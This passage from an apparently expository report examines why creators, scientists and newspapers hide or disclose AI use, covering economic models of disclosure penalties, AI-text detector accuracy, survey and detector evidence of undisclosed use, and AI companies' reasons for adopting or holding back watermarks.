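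This calculation assumes that she loses the same amount whether she admits using AI or somebody exposes her. If she lost more than L/β from exposure, about 1.7 times L here, the law would favour disclosure. But the relevant probability is the chance that she suffers the legal loss, which may be far below 0.6 for a work that never ends up in court. If it were one in a hundred, she would have to lose more than a hundred times as much from exposure as from disclosure for the law to favour disclosure.

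### When a platform wants the rule

Wu and colleagues compare the disclosure rule with a platform that only runs its detector and labels what it finds, without requiring disclosure or penalizing creators. On that platform, a creator with f = 0.3 uses AI because it earns her 0.24, while hand work earns her 0.20. The platform would prefer hand work, because her AI work brings in about 0.70 in revenue on average and her handmade work would bring in 1. Using AI saves her 0.25 in production costs, but the platform gets no share of that saving. A disclosure rule with a penalty makes her choose hand work instead.

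In the example, the platform's best penalty is 0.24, just enough to end hiding. It raises the platform's profit per creator by less than 3 per cent, from 0.282 to 0.289. Creators' average earnings fall by 17 per cent, from 0.351 to 0.291. Average quality also falls, from 1.15 to 1.09, because the rule discourages AI that does better work than people. Wu and colleagues prove that a disclosure rule always makes AI use more visible and lowers creators' total earnings. Such a rule raises average quality only if AI work is worse than human work.

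They also find that the platform gains from the rule only when both the quality of AI work and the savings from it are moderate. With the example's costs, v must be between about 0.64 and 1.36. Below that range nobody uses AI, so the rule changes nothing. Above it, AI work is valuable enough that the platform loses more from labels and trust discounts than it gains from discouraging the weaker AI content. If v stays at 1.2, the platform gains only if AI cuts production costs by between 28 and 91 per cent. With smaller savings, creators have little reason to use AI against the platform's interest.

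As AI improves, a platform that keeps the rule eventually does best with no penalty. In the example, the best penalty rises from 0.24 at v = 1.2 to 0.31 at v = 1.3 and stays there until v reaches about 1.88, though it deters less and less. At v = 1.5, 21 per cent of creators hide their AI use despite the penalty. Above 1.88, the best penalty drops straight to zero. At v = 2, nobody works by hand, 77 per cent hide their AI use and 23 per cent disclose it.

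The drop to zero occurs because, once AI has displaced hand work, a modest penalty can only push creators towards the option that earns both them and the platform less. Hidden and disclosed AI cost the same to produce, so without a penalty creators already pick whichever brings in more revenue, and the platform takes a share of it.

However, a platform free to choose would drop the rule at v = 1.36, so the best penalties beyond that point matter for a platform legally required to keep it. If the law lets that platform set the penalty, the model predicts that the platform will ask creators about AI but eventually punish nobody for hiding it.

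### Wrongly flagged human work

The detector in Wu and colleagues' model correctly classifies 60 per cent of human work and 60 per cent of AI work, so before any appeal it wrongly flags 40 per cent of human work. They assume that an appeal always corrects the mistake and costs nothing.

The results are sensitive to how often appeals fail. Suppose that one appeal in five fails, which leaves 8 per cent of human work flagged, and that viewers and the platform treat that work as hidden AI. With p = 0.3, the hand worker at f = 0.5 then expects to earn 0.15 instead of 0.20. She could earn 0.17 by using AI and disclosing it, so a penalty meant to protect human work would give her a reason to switch to AI.

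Good detectors now make far fewer mistakes than the one in the model. The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors, using versions available in June 2026, on 495 passages written by humans. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 4 per cent. But a platform could choose a bad detector. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that other detectors tested by the writers' organisation misclassified every human text.

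### Detection that moves

The model also holds β fixed, but a creator can lower it by changing her prompt. In the example, hiding would end even without a penalty if a detector caught more than about 81 per cent of hidden AI. Epoch AI's three detectors caught at least 99 per cent of text that models wrote from a short prompt. When the models imitated a particular author from five sample passages, the detectors caught 82 to 90 per cent, and only 71 to 76 per cent for scientific writing.

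The platform can also change β by lowering the score at which its detector labels a text AI-made. Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that a lower threshold catches more hidden AI use but also leads to more false accusations. They suggest that detector users first decide what rate of false accusations they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match. They also expect detectors, language models and tools for disguising AI text to keep changing in response to one another, so a penalty that ends hiding this year may not be enough next year.

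Du, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-and-Mouse in the Gallery*, observed such a response on a digital art platform. Creators evaded labels less after the platform made disclosure mandatory. Evasion rebounded when the platform began labelling works automatically from their metadata, because creators adapted to a detection rule they could predict. The study compares behaviour before and after each change on one platform, so other events at the same time could explain part of the effect.

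### AI use by degrees

Creators in the model use AI for the whole work or not at all, but real creators can also use less of it. In an experiment reported in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when others could see how much they used them, and their performance suffered. Their worry about being seen to rely on AI had some basis, because workers who chose partners for a later task, and were paid according to the partner's accuracy, penalised three extra uses of AI slightly more than one wrong answer. *The Indirect Disclosure Effect* argues that research on labels has paid too little attention to how mandatory disclosure affects creators themselves.

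Light use of AI makes hiding more attractive if audiences react strongly to any AI. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auction experiments by Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas in which even minimal AI involvement made people value art much less. Suppose the novelist uses a chatbot only to polish her prose, which saves a tenth of her costs (δ = 0.9) and improves the result by 2 per cent (v = 1.02). Readers still value a labelled book half as much, but a detector catches such light editing only one time in ten. Without a penalty, she earns 0.22 by hiding, 0.20 by writing by hand and −0.09 by disclosing. A very low f would therefore be enough to make hiding less profitable than writing by hand, but only a very high f would make it less profitable than disclosing.

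### What viewers infer from a missing label

Viewers in the model treat every unlabelled work as human-made. With no penalty, about 41 per cent of the works that end up unlabelled were made with hidden AI use that the detector missed. Viewers who realised this would start to value unlabelled work less, and creators who work by hand would lose income along with those who hide their AI use.

With a penalty of 0.2, works that hide AI use make up only about 7 per cent of unlabelled works, so a missing label becomes decent evidence of human work. Better enforcement can therefore make hiding more profitable for anyone who still evades the label, an effect that Wu and colleagues' model can't capture. Du and colleagues found that unlabelled works did get more engagement and sales after automatic labelling began.

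*What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* (2025) suggests another gap in the model. The influences it lists include detectability, penalties and stigma, which correspond closely to β, p and f, but also how common disclosure is among other writers, which the model leaves out. If most of them disclose, a writer who says nothing stands out, and the unravelling that Milgrom described could begin after all.

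### Models that reach other conclusions

Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, model workers who can buy AI output and submit it as their own. Employers can't tell it from human work, but in the model's main outcome they still work out how able each worker is. Less able workers buy AI output, so stronger workers must submit more to stand apart from them. Unless AI is very cheap, the strongest workers buy none and work harder than they did before AI.

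The two models also differ on who gains from exposing AI use. For Wu and colleagues, a disclosure rule always lowers creators' total earnings. Cetemen and Ozdenoren find that in education, where an essay has no value except as evidence of ability, no student gains from access to AI and most lose. A perfect watermark would shut down the market for bought essays and leave no student worse off. The results differ because a good AI video, unlike the essay, gives its audience something they want. Where the output does have value, Cetemen and Ozdenoren find that watermarks can help or harm.

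*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) adds an AI provider that chooses its prices and product with these effects in mind. An employer sees an applicant's cover letter but not how she wrote it, and can also hold a supervised work trial. Longer trials can reveal less about applicants than shorter ones, because the provider may respond by switching its customers. It stops selling to strong applicants, whose letters set them apart, and sells to weak ones, whose letters then look the same as those that strong applicants write by hand. Wu and colleagues' model has no such provider, so nobody in it profits from making hidden AI work harder to distinguish from human work.

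An employer can benefit from hiding AI use from its own staff even if nobody dislikes AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models an employer who replaces some members of a team with AI and worries that the remaining humans will slack off. In the model, the employer does better when workers can't tell whether a person or a machine did the task before theirs.

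## Whether creators and firms actually hide AI use

In economic models, many creators hide AI use when audiences value work less for it and detectors often miss it. It is hard to observe whether creators actually do this, because those who hide AI use successfully leave no record of it. Researchers can survey creators about what they concealed and why, but the results depend on honest answers. Researchers can also run detectors on millions of published works, but this measures only non-disclosure, because detectors can't show whether an author kept quiet on purpose.

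### What people admit when asked

Nearly half of employees conceal their use of AI tools, according to a 2025 workplace survey that Carnevale cites, often because they worry that others will think they are cutting corners or doubt their competence. If the figure is right, hiding AI use is common at work. But a survey can easily count two different things as concealment. An employee who passes off a generated sales forecast as her own analysis has hidden something her manager would want to know, while one who doesn't mention that a chatbot shortened an email may have seen no reason to bring it up.

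Polls from companies that sell AI deserve less trust, because those companies benefit when AI use looks normal. Adobe, whose design software includes image generators, surveyed more than 2,500 creative professionals on four continents in 2024, and 83 per cent said they used AI in their work. The figure doesn't show whether they told their clients. *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports on a poll in which half of adults said they would publish work created mainly by AI without disclosing it, although they thought other people should disclose it. These answers are about a hypothetical choice, so they are poor evidence of what anyone has done.

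In a 2025 survey of 5,000 researchers, the journal *Nature* asked whether they had ever let AI write part of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17 per cent said they had and another 47 per cent said they hadn't but would be willing to, according to *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals*. Writing part of a paper goes well beyond the grammar correction that several publishers exempt, so most of the 17 per cent had probably left out a disclosure their journal expected. People also tend to under-report conduct that their colleagues disapprove of, which would make 17 per cent too low.

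Sarah Newman, who directs art and education at Harvard's metaLAB, collects anonymous notes about AI use in a wooden box she sets out at conferences. Boles (2026) quotes several in *Do you have a guilty AI secret?*. One person had used AI to write a speech on a subject they knew nothing about. Another confessed, "I wrote a book using AI and didn't disclose it". The notes can't show how common this is, since people with nothing to confess have little reason to write one. But they do show that some writers regard their undisclosed AI use as a secret, an attitude that a detector can't reveal.

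### Journal articles

Most leading scientific journals require authors to disclose AI use, but published papers rarely include a disclosure. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge in AI-assisted Academic Writing* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70 per cent had a policy on AI, nearly always a duty to disclose. It also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for a disclosure in the methods section or the acknowledgments, and found one in only 76 papers, about 0.1 per cent.

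He and Bu estimated actual AI use by comparing the papers' wording with wording typical of AI output. This method can estimate use across a large group of papers but can't identify which ones used AI. By the first quarter of 2025, the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43 per cent, and He and Bu put the ratio of AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1, which implies an AI share of roughly 17 per cent.

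The gap overstates how often authors broke the rules. The method can't distinguish polished sentences from generated ones, and formulaic technical prose or the English of non-native speakers may resemble AI output. A few journals also collect disclosures in a cover letter or through the submission system, so a search of the published paper won't find them.

Policies had no visible effect on AI use, which grew about equally fast in journals with and without a policy. They may have had little effect on disclosure either. Two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the share of journals that have one and roughly what we would expect if policies made no difference. But with so few papers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

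*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, by Evanko and Di Natale, reports the results of running an AI detector on 46,500 abstracts as submitted to ten American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) journals between 2021 and 2024. The detector flagged 40 abstracts among 18,467 manuscripts from before ChatGPT's release, a false alarm rate of 0.22 per cent. In 2024 it flagged 2,749, or 23 per cent. At the earlier error rate, about 26 of those would be false alarms.

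The AACR required authors to disclose AI use when they submitted a manuscript, but fewer than 25 per cent did, according to a *Nature* report relayed in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). That is still a far higher disclosure rate than He and Bu found. Perhaps authors disclose more readily when they must answer the question before an editor will consider their work.

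Peer reviewers at the same journals had less room to misunderstand the rules, because in late 2023 the AACR banned them from using generative AI at all. Detections fell and then began to climb again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 4.8 per cent of reviewers' comments. Its false alarm rate for such comments had been 0.03 per cent. Some reviewers may have missed the new rule, but those who knew it could not admit using AI without admitting that they had broken it. This is some of the best detector evidence that people conceal AI use rather than simply fail to mention it.

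Estimates for astronomy are much higher. *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance* (2026) counts words that language models use unusually often in 207,111 papers from 2015 to mid-2026. It takes the normal frequency of those words from pre-2020 papers, and their frequency in assisted writing from 392 papers that disclose AI use. By this measure, more than half of recent papers show traces of AI use. Only 0.81 per cent of papers from 2025 disclose it, which is one paper for every 66 that show traces.

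The hardest step is estimating how often astronomers would use these words today if AI didn't exist. An editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics* objects in a blog post, *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), that scientific language was changing long before ChatGPT. The editor would like to see the method tried on two earlier periods, such as 2006–2010 and 2011–2015, to see how much change it detects when no AI was involved. The astronomy study uses three assumptions about how the vocabulary would have developed without AI, but nobody can observe which is right.

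Using disclosed papers as the standard could also bias the result. If authors who disclose AI use rely on it more heavily than those who don't, the method is calibrated to too strong a trace and will miss lightly edited papers. The trace also weakened between 2023 and 2026, when the excess of telltale words more than halved. The study attributes this to authors adapting to the words that reveal AI. That counts as concealment if an author deletes "intricate" to avoid suspicion of using a chatbot, but not if the author deletes it because it has become a cliché.

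Different methods give very different estimates of AI use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) lists earlier estimates for 2024 that range from 12 to 36 per cent, partly because they cover different papers. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reports 90 per cent for papers published in December and archived in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. *Beyond Via* (2026) repeats a warning that accurate estimates may be impossible because there are so many models and ways of using them.

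A study of orthopaedic papers found signs of AI in 90 per cent and a disclosure in 1 per cent. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* argues that deliberate non-compliance is unlikely to be the only reason for that gap, and points to oversensitive detectors and inconsistent guidelines. The ratio of use to disclosure is therefore much less certain than the low rate of disclosure. A higher estimate of use also doesn't necessarily mean more deception, since silence misleads fewer readers once they expect AI in most papers.

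### Newspapers and novels

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. Pangram classed 5.2 per cent of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9 per cent as a mix of human and AI writing. The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use.

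Two of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, so independent checks matter. Jabarian and Imas measured a false alarm rate of 0.08 per cent for Pangram. In a separate collection of opinion articles, Pangram flagged five of the 5,029 published before December 2022, about 0.1 per cent. At that rate, false alarms would account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged news articles. In a test sample, a rival detector, GPTZero, agreed with 98.4 per cent of Pangram's "human" verdicts but only 78.4 per cent of its "AI" verdicts. The researchers think the two products disagree mainly about how to classify articles that mix human and AI writing.

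The share of flagged articles without a disclosure may be somewhat lower than in the sample. Advance Publications, a newspaper group, discloses AI use for weather reports, and Pangram flagged 81 per cent of the group's weather coverage. A sample of one article per newspaper gives little weight to many labelled forecasts from a few sites.

AI use also varied with the kind of newspaper and writer. Pangram flagged 9.3 per cent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, against 1.7 per cent at larger ones. At *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.6 per cent of opinion pieces and 0.7 per cent of other articles. Much of the opinion writing came from guests such as politicians and executives, while regular columnists had rates below 0.5 per cent. Guests generally don't work under a newsroom's rules, so an editor who never asks them about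 AI may unknowingly publish a chatbot draft.

Of the 200 newspapers in the sample, 186 had no public AI policy, 12 allowed AI and two prohibited it. Staff at *The Michigan Daily*, one of the two, can lose their jobs for using AI for content. A writer there who used a chatbot would have a strong reason to hide it, while a reporter at a paper without a policy might see it as an ordinary writing tool, like a word processor.

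Some reporters may not know that their articles contain AI writing. Pangram classified a story in the *Calexico Chronicle* as human-written, but Russell and colleagues found a quotation in it that looked AI-generated and had probably reached the reporter in that form. The person who supplied the quotation had apparently not mentioned how they wrote it, so the reporter had nothing to disclose.

None of the self-published Amazon novels in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues disclosed AI use to readers, although an AI detector found substantial AI text in a fifth of them. Amazon privately asks authors whether they used AI. Some authors whose novels were flagged may have answered truthfully, and the detector can't distinguish them from those who lied.

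### Mathematicians begin to disclose

Some authors disclose their AI use. According to Abrishami's data report for Epoch AI, *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged AI rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August. Preprints are papers that authors post online before journal review. By late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

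*On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) covers all 152 new preprints in two fields during one week of September. Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read their statements on AI use one by one. In 53 preprints, the authors reported using AI for the mathematics itself, and in eight they reported other uses, such as language editing. In six, they stated that they had used no AI. The remaining 85, or 56 per cent of the total, had no statement.

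People who had used AI wrote 61 of the 67 statements about AI use. Some of the 85 papers without a statement surely came from people who had not used AI and saw no need to say so. Unravelling would have to start with these non-users, but in De Bie's sample they mostly said nothing, so a reader could infer little from a missing statement. De Bie now asks mathematicians who use no AI to say so, and reports that some need convincing.

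Disclosure of AI use in mathematics rose too fast for ordinary turnover among authors to explain, but the rise could reflect more AI use, more candour or both. Counting words typical of AI writing won't settle this, because if a model suggests the central step of a proof and the mathematician writes it up in her own words, the text may contain no trace of AI. Mathematicians may also lose less by admitting AI use than novelists do, because a reader can check a proof without trusting the person who wrote it.

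De Bie emailed every paper's authors and asked those without a statement to add one, even if they had used no AI. He had received 33 replies by the time he wrote, and several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision. Authors who agreed after one email were probably not determined to hide anything. Those who never answered may have been, or they may have had too much email to reply. Some authors disclosed that they had used AI but refused to name the model.

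### Six thousand registrations

US copyright registrations also give some evidence of disclosure, since applicants must exclude AI-generated material above a minimal amount from their claims. Shira Perlmutter, who heads the Copyright Office, said on 21 April 2026 that it had issued more than 6,000 registrations for works that contain such material and follow its guidance (Schliep, 2026, *Copyright Head Touts 6,000 Registrations Of Human-AI Works*). The Office receives roughly half a million applications a year, according to a lawyer in *My Own Three Hands*, a conference panel on registration (Gates, Backman and colleagues). At that rate, it would have received about 1.5 million in the three years after it published the guidance, and the 6,000 registrations would be around 0.4 per cent of them.

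A disclosure rate of 0.4 per cent is compatible with almost any amount of concealment. If only 0.4 per cent of the works contained enough generated material to require disclosure, every applicant could have told the truth. If 10 per cent did, about 150,000 applicants should have disclosed it, but only 4 per cent of them did.

The share would probably be low even if every applicant were honest. Someone whose picture came straight from a generator has little reason to pay for an application that the Office would refuse. Many authors use AI only to correct or polish their own prose, which may fall below the threshold. Others work in trades that have been slow to adopt generators, or register photographs and songs they made years ago. The figure also counts only issued registrations, so it leaves out applicants who disclosed AI use but were refused or were still waiting for a decision.

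However, the surveys and detector studies strongly suggest that more than one work in 250 contains substantial generated material. The Office could narrow the range by asking the applicants behind a random sample of recent registrations how they made their works. A detector could help with the novels, though it couldn't show who had revised a generated chapter enough to claim it. Without such an audit, the 6,000 registrations mainly show that some applicants are willing to give up part of their claim by disclosing AI use.

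### Designers who expect a label

All these counts treat the work as finished before anyone decides whether to disclose. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow and colleagues examined whether creators make something different when they expect viewers to learn that AI was used. Design students used an image generator to create two pictures on the theme "What Is Beauty?" They were told to assume that viewers would not be told about the AI for the first picture, but would be for the second.

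Many students tried to make the picture look as if AI had not generated it when they expected no label. Twelve worked to keep the details realistic, compared with one when they expected a label. Ten tried to avoid errors typical of generators, compared with none. Eight imitated photographs, and one of them entered camera settings and lens data into the prompt. The researchers count these choices as concealing AI use, though a student might also fix an error such as a sixth finger just to make a better picture.

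When the students expected the label, they reversed many of these choices. Sixteen chose surreal or imaginative effects, compared with three before, and four deliberately showed off the generator's flaws. They also tended to leave more to the generator. From the first picture to the second, the number who started with a firm mental image fell from nine to three, and the number who took their inspiration from the generator rose from five to eleven. They spent an average of 3.6 hours on the second picture, down from 4.7 on the first.

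Every student made the unlabelled picture first, so some of the difference could come from their knowing the tool better or being tired of the theme by the second picture. The researchers ran a second experiment with designers and recorded the time they spent and the number and length of their prompts. From both experiments, the researchers conclude that most creators who expect disclosure withdraw from the creative process and leave more of it to the AI. They attribute this to a fear that audiences won't recognise the creator's contribution.

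The researchers then showed ten of the students' pictures to members of the public. Pictures by students who expected a label scored 1.13 points higher for novelty on a seven-point scale and 0.47 lower for appeal, with no clear difference in quality. Telling viewers about the AI lowered the quality score by 0.92 points out of ten. This probably overstates the effect of disclosing AI use instead of saying nothing, because the researchers falsely told the other viewers that a professional designer had used traditional software such as Photoshop.

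If the effect holds outside the laboratory, a mandatory label changes the work as well as informing the audience. An illustrator who would have spent a day steering a generator towards her own idea may accept the first striking image it produces, since the label will read "made with AI" either way. A label that described her contribution might give her more reason to contribute. The students' attempts at realism also show that people will disguise AI output even when no buyer, employer or royalty is at stake, although the instructions had invited them to imagine an uninformed viewer.

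### How hidden use comes out

In May 2026, *The New York Times* found misattributed or fabricated quotations in a book about truth in the age of AI, and the author then acknowledged using AI to write it, as Boles recounts. The errors exposed the AI use without a watermark, because false quotations can be checked with the people supposed to have said them. The author's reputation suffered for both the errors and the AI use, so it is impossible to say how much of the damage came from the AI use alone.

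Russell and colleagues concluded that the reporters at *Argonaut*, an online newspaper in their study, were AI personas. Pangram classified every article by these reporters as AI-generated, and the researchers could find no details about any of them. A byline with an invented name leads readers to believe that a person wrote the article, so using one goes further than not disclosing AI use and comes close to falsely denying it. The researchers report no penalty for the newspaper, and a site without real reporters has no staff whose careers could suffer.

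The horror novel *Shy Girl*, which Hachette dropped, remains the clearest case of a financial loss. An unproven accusation can also hurt a writer. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* had to respond to allegations that AI had generated one of its prize-winning stories, though the author denied them. Readers who can't see the drafts have no good way to settle such a dispute, so an honest author may never be fully cleared of suspicion.

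Most of these cases came to light because the person was careless or attracted unusual attention. Carnevale cites a *New York Times* report that some romance novelists use AI without telling readers. Those novelists are less likely to be caught if they check their facts and never win a prize. The known cases are therefore better evidence of what gets people caught than of how many people hide AI use or what a typical person who hides it loses.

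### Telling motives apart

He and Bu suggest that authors may not know the new policies, may be unsure how much AI use they must report, or may fear that editors and reviewers will doubt their originality. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) put the last explanation in its headline. That explanation is plausible, given how audiences treat disclosed AI use, but He and Bu inferred it from other research and did not ask the researchers whose papers lacked a declaration.

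They describe authors' reluctance as a "cautious approach". Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford, in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, that he would call it "a lie" and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. The comparison fits an author who answers no to a direct question about AI on a submission form, but it is unfair to one who had a chatbot polish a few paragraphs and reasonably thought the journal didn't expect them to report it. Glynn also criticises publishers who exempt "light editing", because nobody can tell where it ends.

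Shigeki Matsubara, an obstetrician, adds that journals rarely explain how disclosing AI use affects their judgement of a paper. Matsubara's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* (2026) describes one author who submits polished English and fears a lower score for admitting AI help. Another has important results but awkward English, and fears the journal will ask why they didn't use AI. An author who hides AI use could be doing so out of both fear and confusion, and a survey that allowed only one answer would miss one of those reasons.

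Editors interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* also weren't always sure that authors knew the requirements. One said that the journal's policy suggested putting AI statements in the methods section, but that authors put them at the end, among the acknowledgements. Newman, who collects the anonymous notes, likewise thinks that people "don't know what the rules are".

Creators also forget that they used AI, like the musicians in Cooper's example. The Copyright Office makes allowance for applicants who can't separate the generated material from the rest, but that helps only those who remember using AI. Dori Hanswirth, a copyright lawyer on the panel that Gates and colleagues published, pointed to another motive, which is that people don't want to show their prompts. An artist may guard prompts as a trade secret without being ashamed of using AI.

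None of these studies isolates the effect of copyright, but they show that many people don't disclose AI use in fields where copyright hardly matters. Copyright can't explain much of the silence there. Scientists build careers on citations and rarely earn licence fees from their papers. He and Bu found that AI use grew fastest in journals with a high share of open-access articles, which anyone may read and often reuse. Most newspaper stories lose their commercial value within days, and a reviewer's report has almost no commercial value.

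Fear of losing copyright could still matter a great deal to illustrators and studios whose income depends on licensing, but there is the least evidence about them. The registration count doesn't separate people who hid AI use to keep a broader copyright claim from people who had nothing to report, and detector studies of novels can't show whether an author feared losing copyright or losing readers.

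An experiment could separate these fears. Researchers could ask illustrators who had used a generator for a commission to write the description that buyers would see, after telling a random half of them that American law doesn't protect generated pictures. If the informed half disclosed AI use less often, copyright would be the likely reason, because both halves would face the same buyers and stigma. Comparing American illustrators with Chinese ones, who can sometimes win protection by documenting their prompts, would be cheaper but harder to interpret, since Chinese buyers may also feel differently about AI.

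## Why AI companies hesitate to mark what their systems produce

An illustrator who fears losing commissions if clients learn that she uses AI has a reason to choose an image generator that doesn't mark its pictures. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) argue in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that the risk of losing users to competitors that don't mark their output discourages companies from acting alone.

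Marks make it easier for AI companies to filter AI-generated material out of their training data. Models get worse when they are trained on such material, a problem known as model collapse. But a company can filter out its rivals' marked output without marking its own.

### The company that marks alone

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies A and B each earn 100 when neither marks its output. If only one marks, it loses customers worth 30 to the other. Marking by either company also earns each company 10, because both get cleaner training data. The last column adds a fine of 100 for unmarked output, with a one-in-four chance of being caught, so not marking costs a company 25 on average.

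| Who marks | Profit without a rule | Profit with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both | A 120, B 120 | A 120, B 120 |
| Only A | A 80, B 140 | A 80, B 115 |
| Only B | A 140, B 80 | A 115, B 80 |
| Neither | A 100, B 100 | A 75, B 75 |

Without a rule requiring marks, each company earns 20 more by leaving its output unmarked, whatever the other does. So neither marks, and each earns 100 instead of the 120 it would have earned if both had marked. With a rule that fines unmarked output, each earns 5 more by marking, so both mark and neither pays a fine. A company may therefore welcome a law that requires marking, even if it would not mark its output alone.

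The rule works only if it covers the alternatives customers would switch to. If B operates where the regulator can't enforce the rule, A still drops to 80 when it marks. Customers can also leave both companies for an open model, which they run on their own computers with watermarking switched off. If each company lost more than 20 this way, both would be worse off with the rule than if nobody marked. If cleaner training data is worth much less than 10, even a small loss of customers would turn the companies against the rule.

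### OpenAI's unused text watermark

OpenAI had a text watermark years before it used one. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working with the company, devised the method in autumn 2022, and his colleague Hendrik Kirchner built and tested it. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson recalls that OpenAI's leaders decided against using it mainly because they worried that customers would dislike the watermark and switch to a model without one.

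*The Wall Street Journal* revealed in 2024 that OpenAI had decided to hold back a watermark for ChatGPT's text. Internal documents described the watermark as "99.9% effective", according to Search Engine Journal's summary of the investigation. In a 2023 survey by the company, almost 30 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. The survey also found strong support worldwide for AI detection tools, so people evidently can like detection in general and still not want it applied to their own text.

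The survey doesn't show that OpenAI would have lost 30 per cent of its business. Users risked nothing by saying they would use ChatGPT less, and using it less is not the same as leaving. Their reasons are also unclear from the figure. Some may have wanted to hide their use of AI, while others may have expected worse prose or feared false accusations.

In public, OpenAI gave different reasons. A spokesperson quoted by BTW Media mentioned "susceptibility to circumvention by bad actors", and anyone could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text. The spokesperson also mentioned a disproportionate effect on groups such as non-English speakers, and OpenAI said that marking might discourage non-native speakers from using a helpful writing tool. That concern makes sense mainly if readers think less of marked text. A scientist who writes in her third language and fears that reviewers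 will penalise her for using a chatbot has much the same motive for hiding it as the illustrator, though more people would sympathise with her.

OpenAI changed course in October 2026, when *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presented its textGrain watermark as a response to the EU AI Act. The signal still mostly disappears when somebody rewords or translates the text, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. OpenAI went ahead anyway once the law required marks, so circumvention can't have been a decisive objection by itself. Aaronson had hoped that California would solve what he calls the "collective-action problem", but its law left out text, and he credits the EU with solving it.

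ChatGPT's text carries the watermark by default only in the EU, where OpenAI's competitors have the same duty. This fits the two-company example, although OpenAI says that starting in one region gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". The company could now check its survey answers against actual behavior by comparing how ChatGPT use changes in the EU and elsewhere. A small difference wouldn't prove that users don't mind being found out, because many won't know about the watermark and few outsiders can test for it.

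### What the large companies mark now

Anthropic marks text worldwide, including text that customers get through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with the text watermark. On six older ones, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words. Anthropic also attaches content credentials to files such as PNG and JPEG images.

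Google uses its SynthID watermark in most of the text, images, audio and video that its AI produces, according to Information Age. It began marking text in 2024, two years before the European duty took effect. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) notes that this drew far less public attention than Anthropic's launch.

Google began marking its output before any rule required it, and Anthropic marks text even in countries without such a rule. Both contradict the prediction that no company will mark its output unless required to. They may be willing to do so partly because they restrict who can check for the mark. A freelancer who hides her chatbot use from an editor loses little if the editor can't detect the mark. Aaronson complains that Google limited access to its text detector so heavily that it was of little use to academics who wanted to catch cheating students. Anthropic opens its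 text detector only to approved organisations, such as regulators, newsrooms and educational bodies, and to some business customers who must check their own output. A student could therefore still be caught if their college gains access.

The restrictions also have a security purpose. Anyone with unlimited access to a detector could keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared, or work out how to make human writing appear marked. Nemecek and colleagues propose limiting the number of public checks and giving accredited auditors wider access, which would let an editor test a suspicious manuscript without giving an attacker thousands of attempts.

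Companies have been more open about marks in pictures and sound. OpenAI marks both and lets anyone check for the marks. According to its help pages, it adds a visible mark to an image only if the user asks for one, so the illustrator's clients won't notice anything unless they run a check. Meta attaches C2PA metadata to generated media, according to InfoQ (2026), and has used its AudioSeal watermark on generated audio. Marking was less consistent until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) compared leading AI developers in July 2025 and found no watermarking at some of them.

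### Fifty image generators

Rijsbosch and colleagues made the best count of how many image generators mark their output, examining 50 before the European duty applied. Ten of the systems, such as ChatGPT and Midjourney, came from companies that build their own models and offer them directly to the public. Another 30 came from the top results for "AI image generation" in Google Search and Apple's App Store. Of these 30, half obtained their pictures from another company's model through a paid connection, and half used other people's models under their own brand. The last ten ran on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

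The researchers generated at least two pictures with each system. One prompt asked for "A PhD student", and the other for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to depict Trump, they asked for a flood in Maastricht instead. They then read each company's documentation and any available code, inspected the files' metadata, checked for content credentials and ran the two publicly available watermark detectors.

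They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 systems, or 38 per cent. Five of the 19 marked only some of their pictures, so only 28 per cent marked consistently. The differences between kinds of provider were large:

| Kind of provider | Systems with some machine-readable mark |
|---|---|
| Companies using their own models | 8 of 10 |
| Services connected to another company's model | 6 of 15 |
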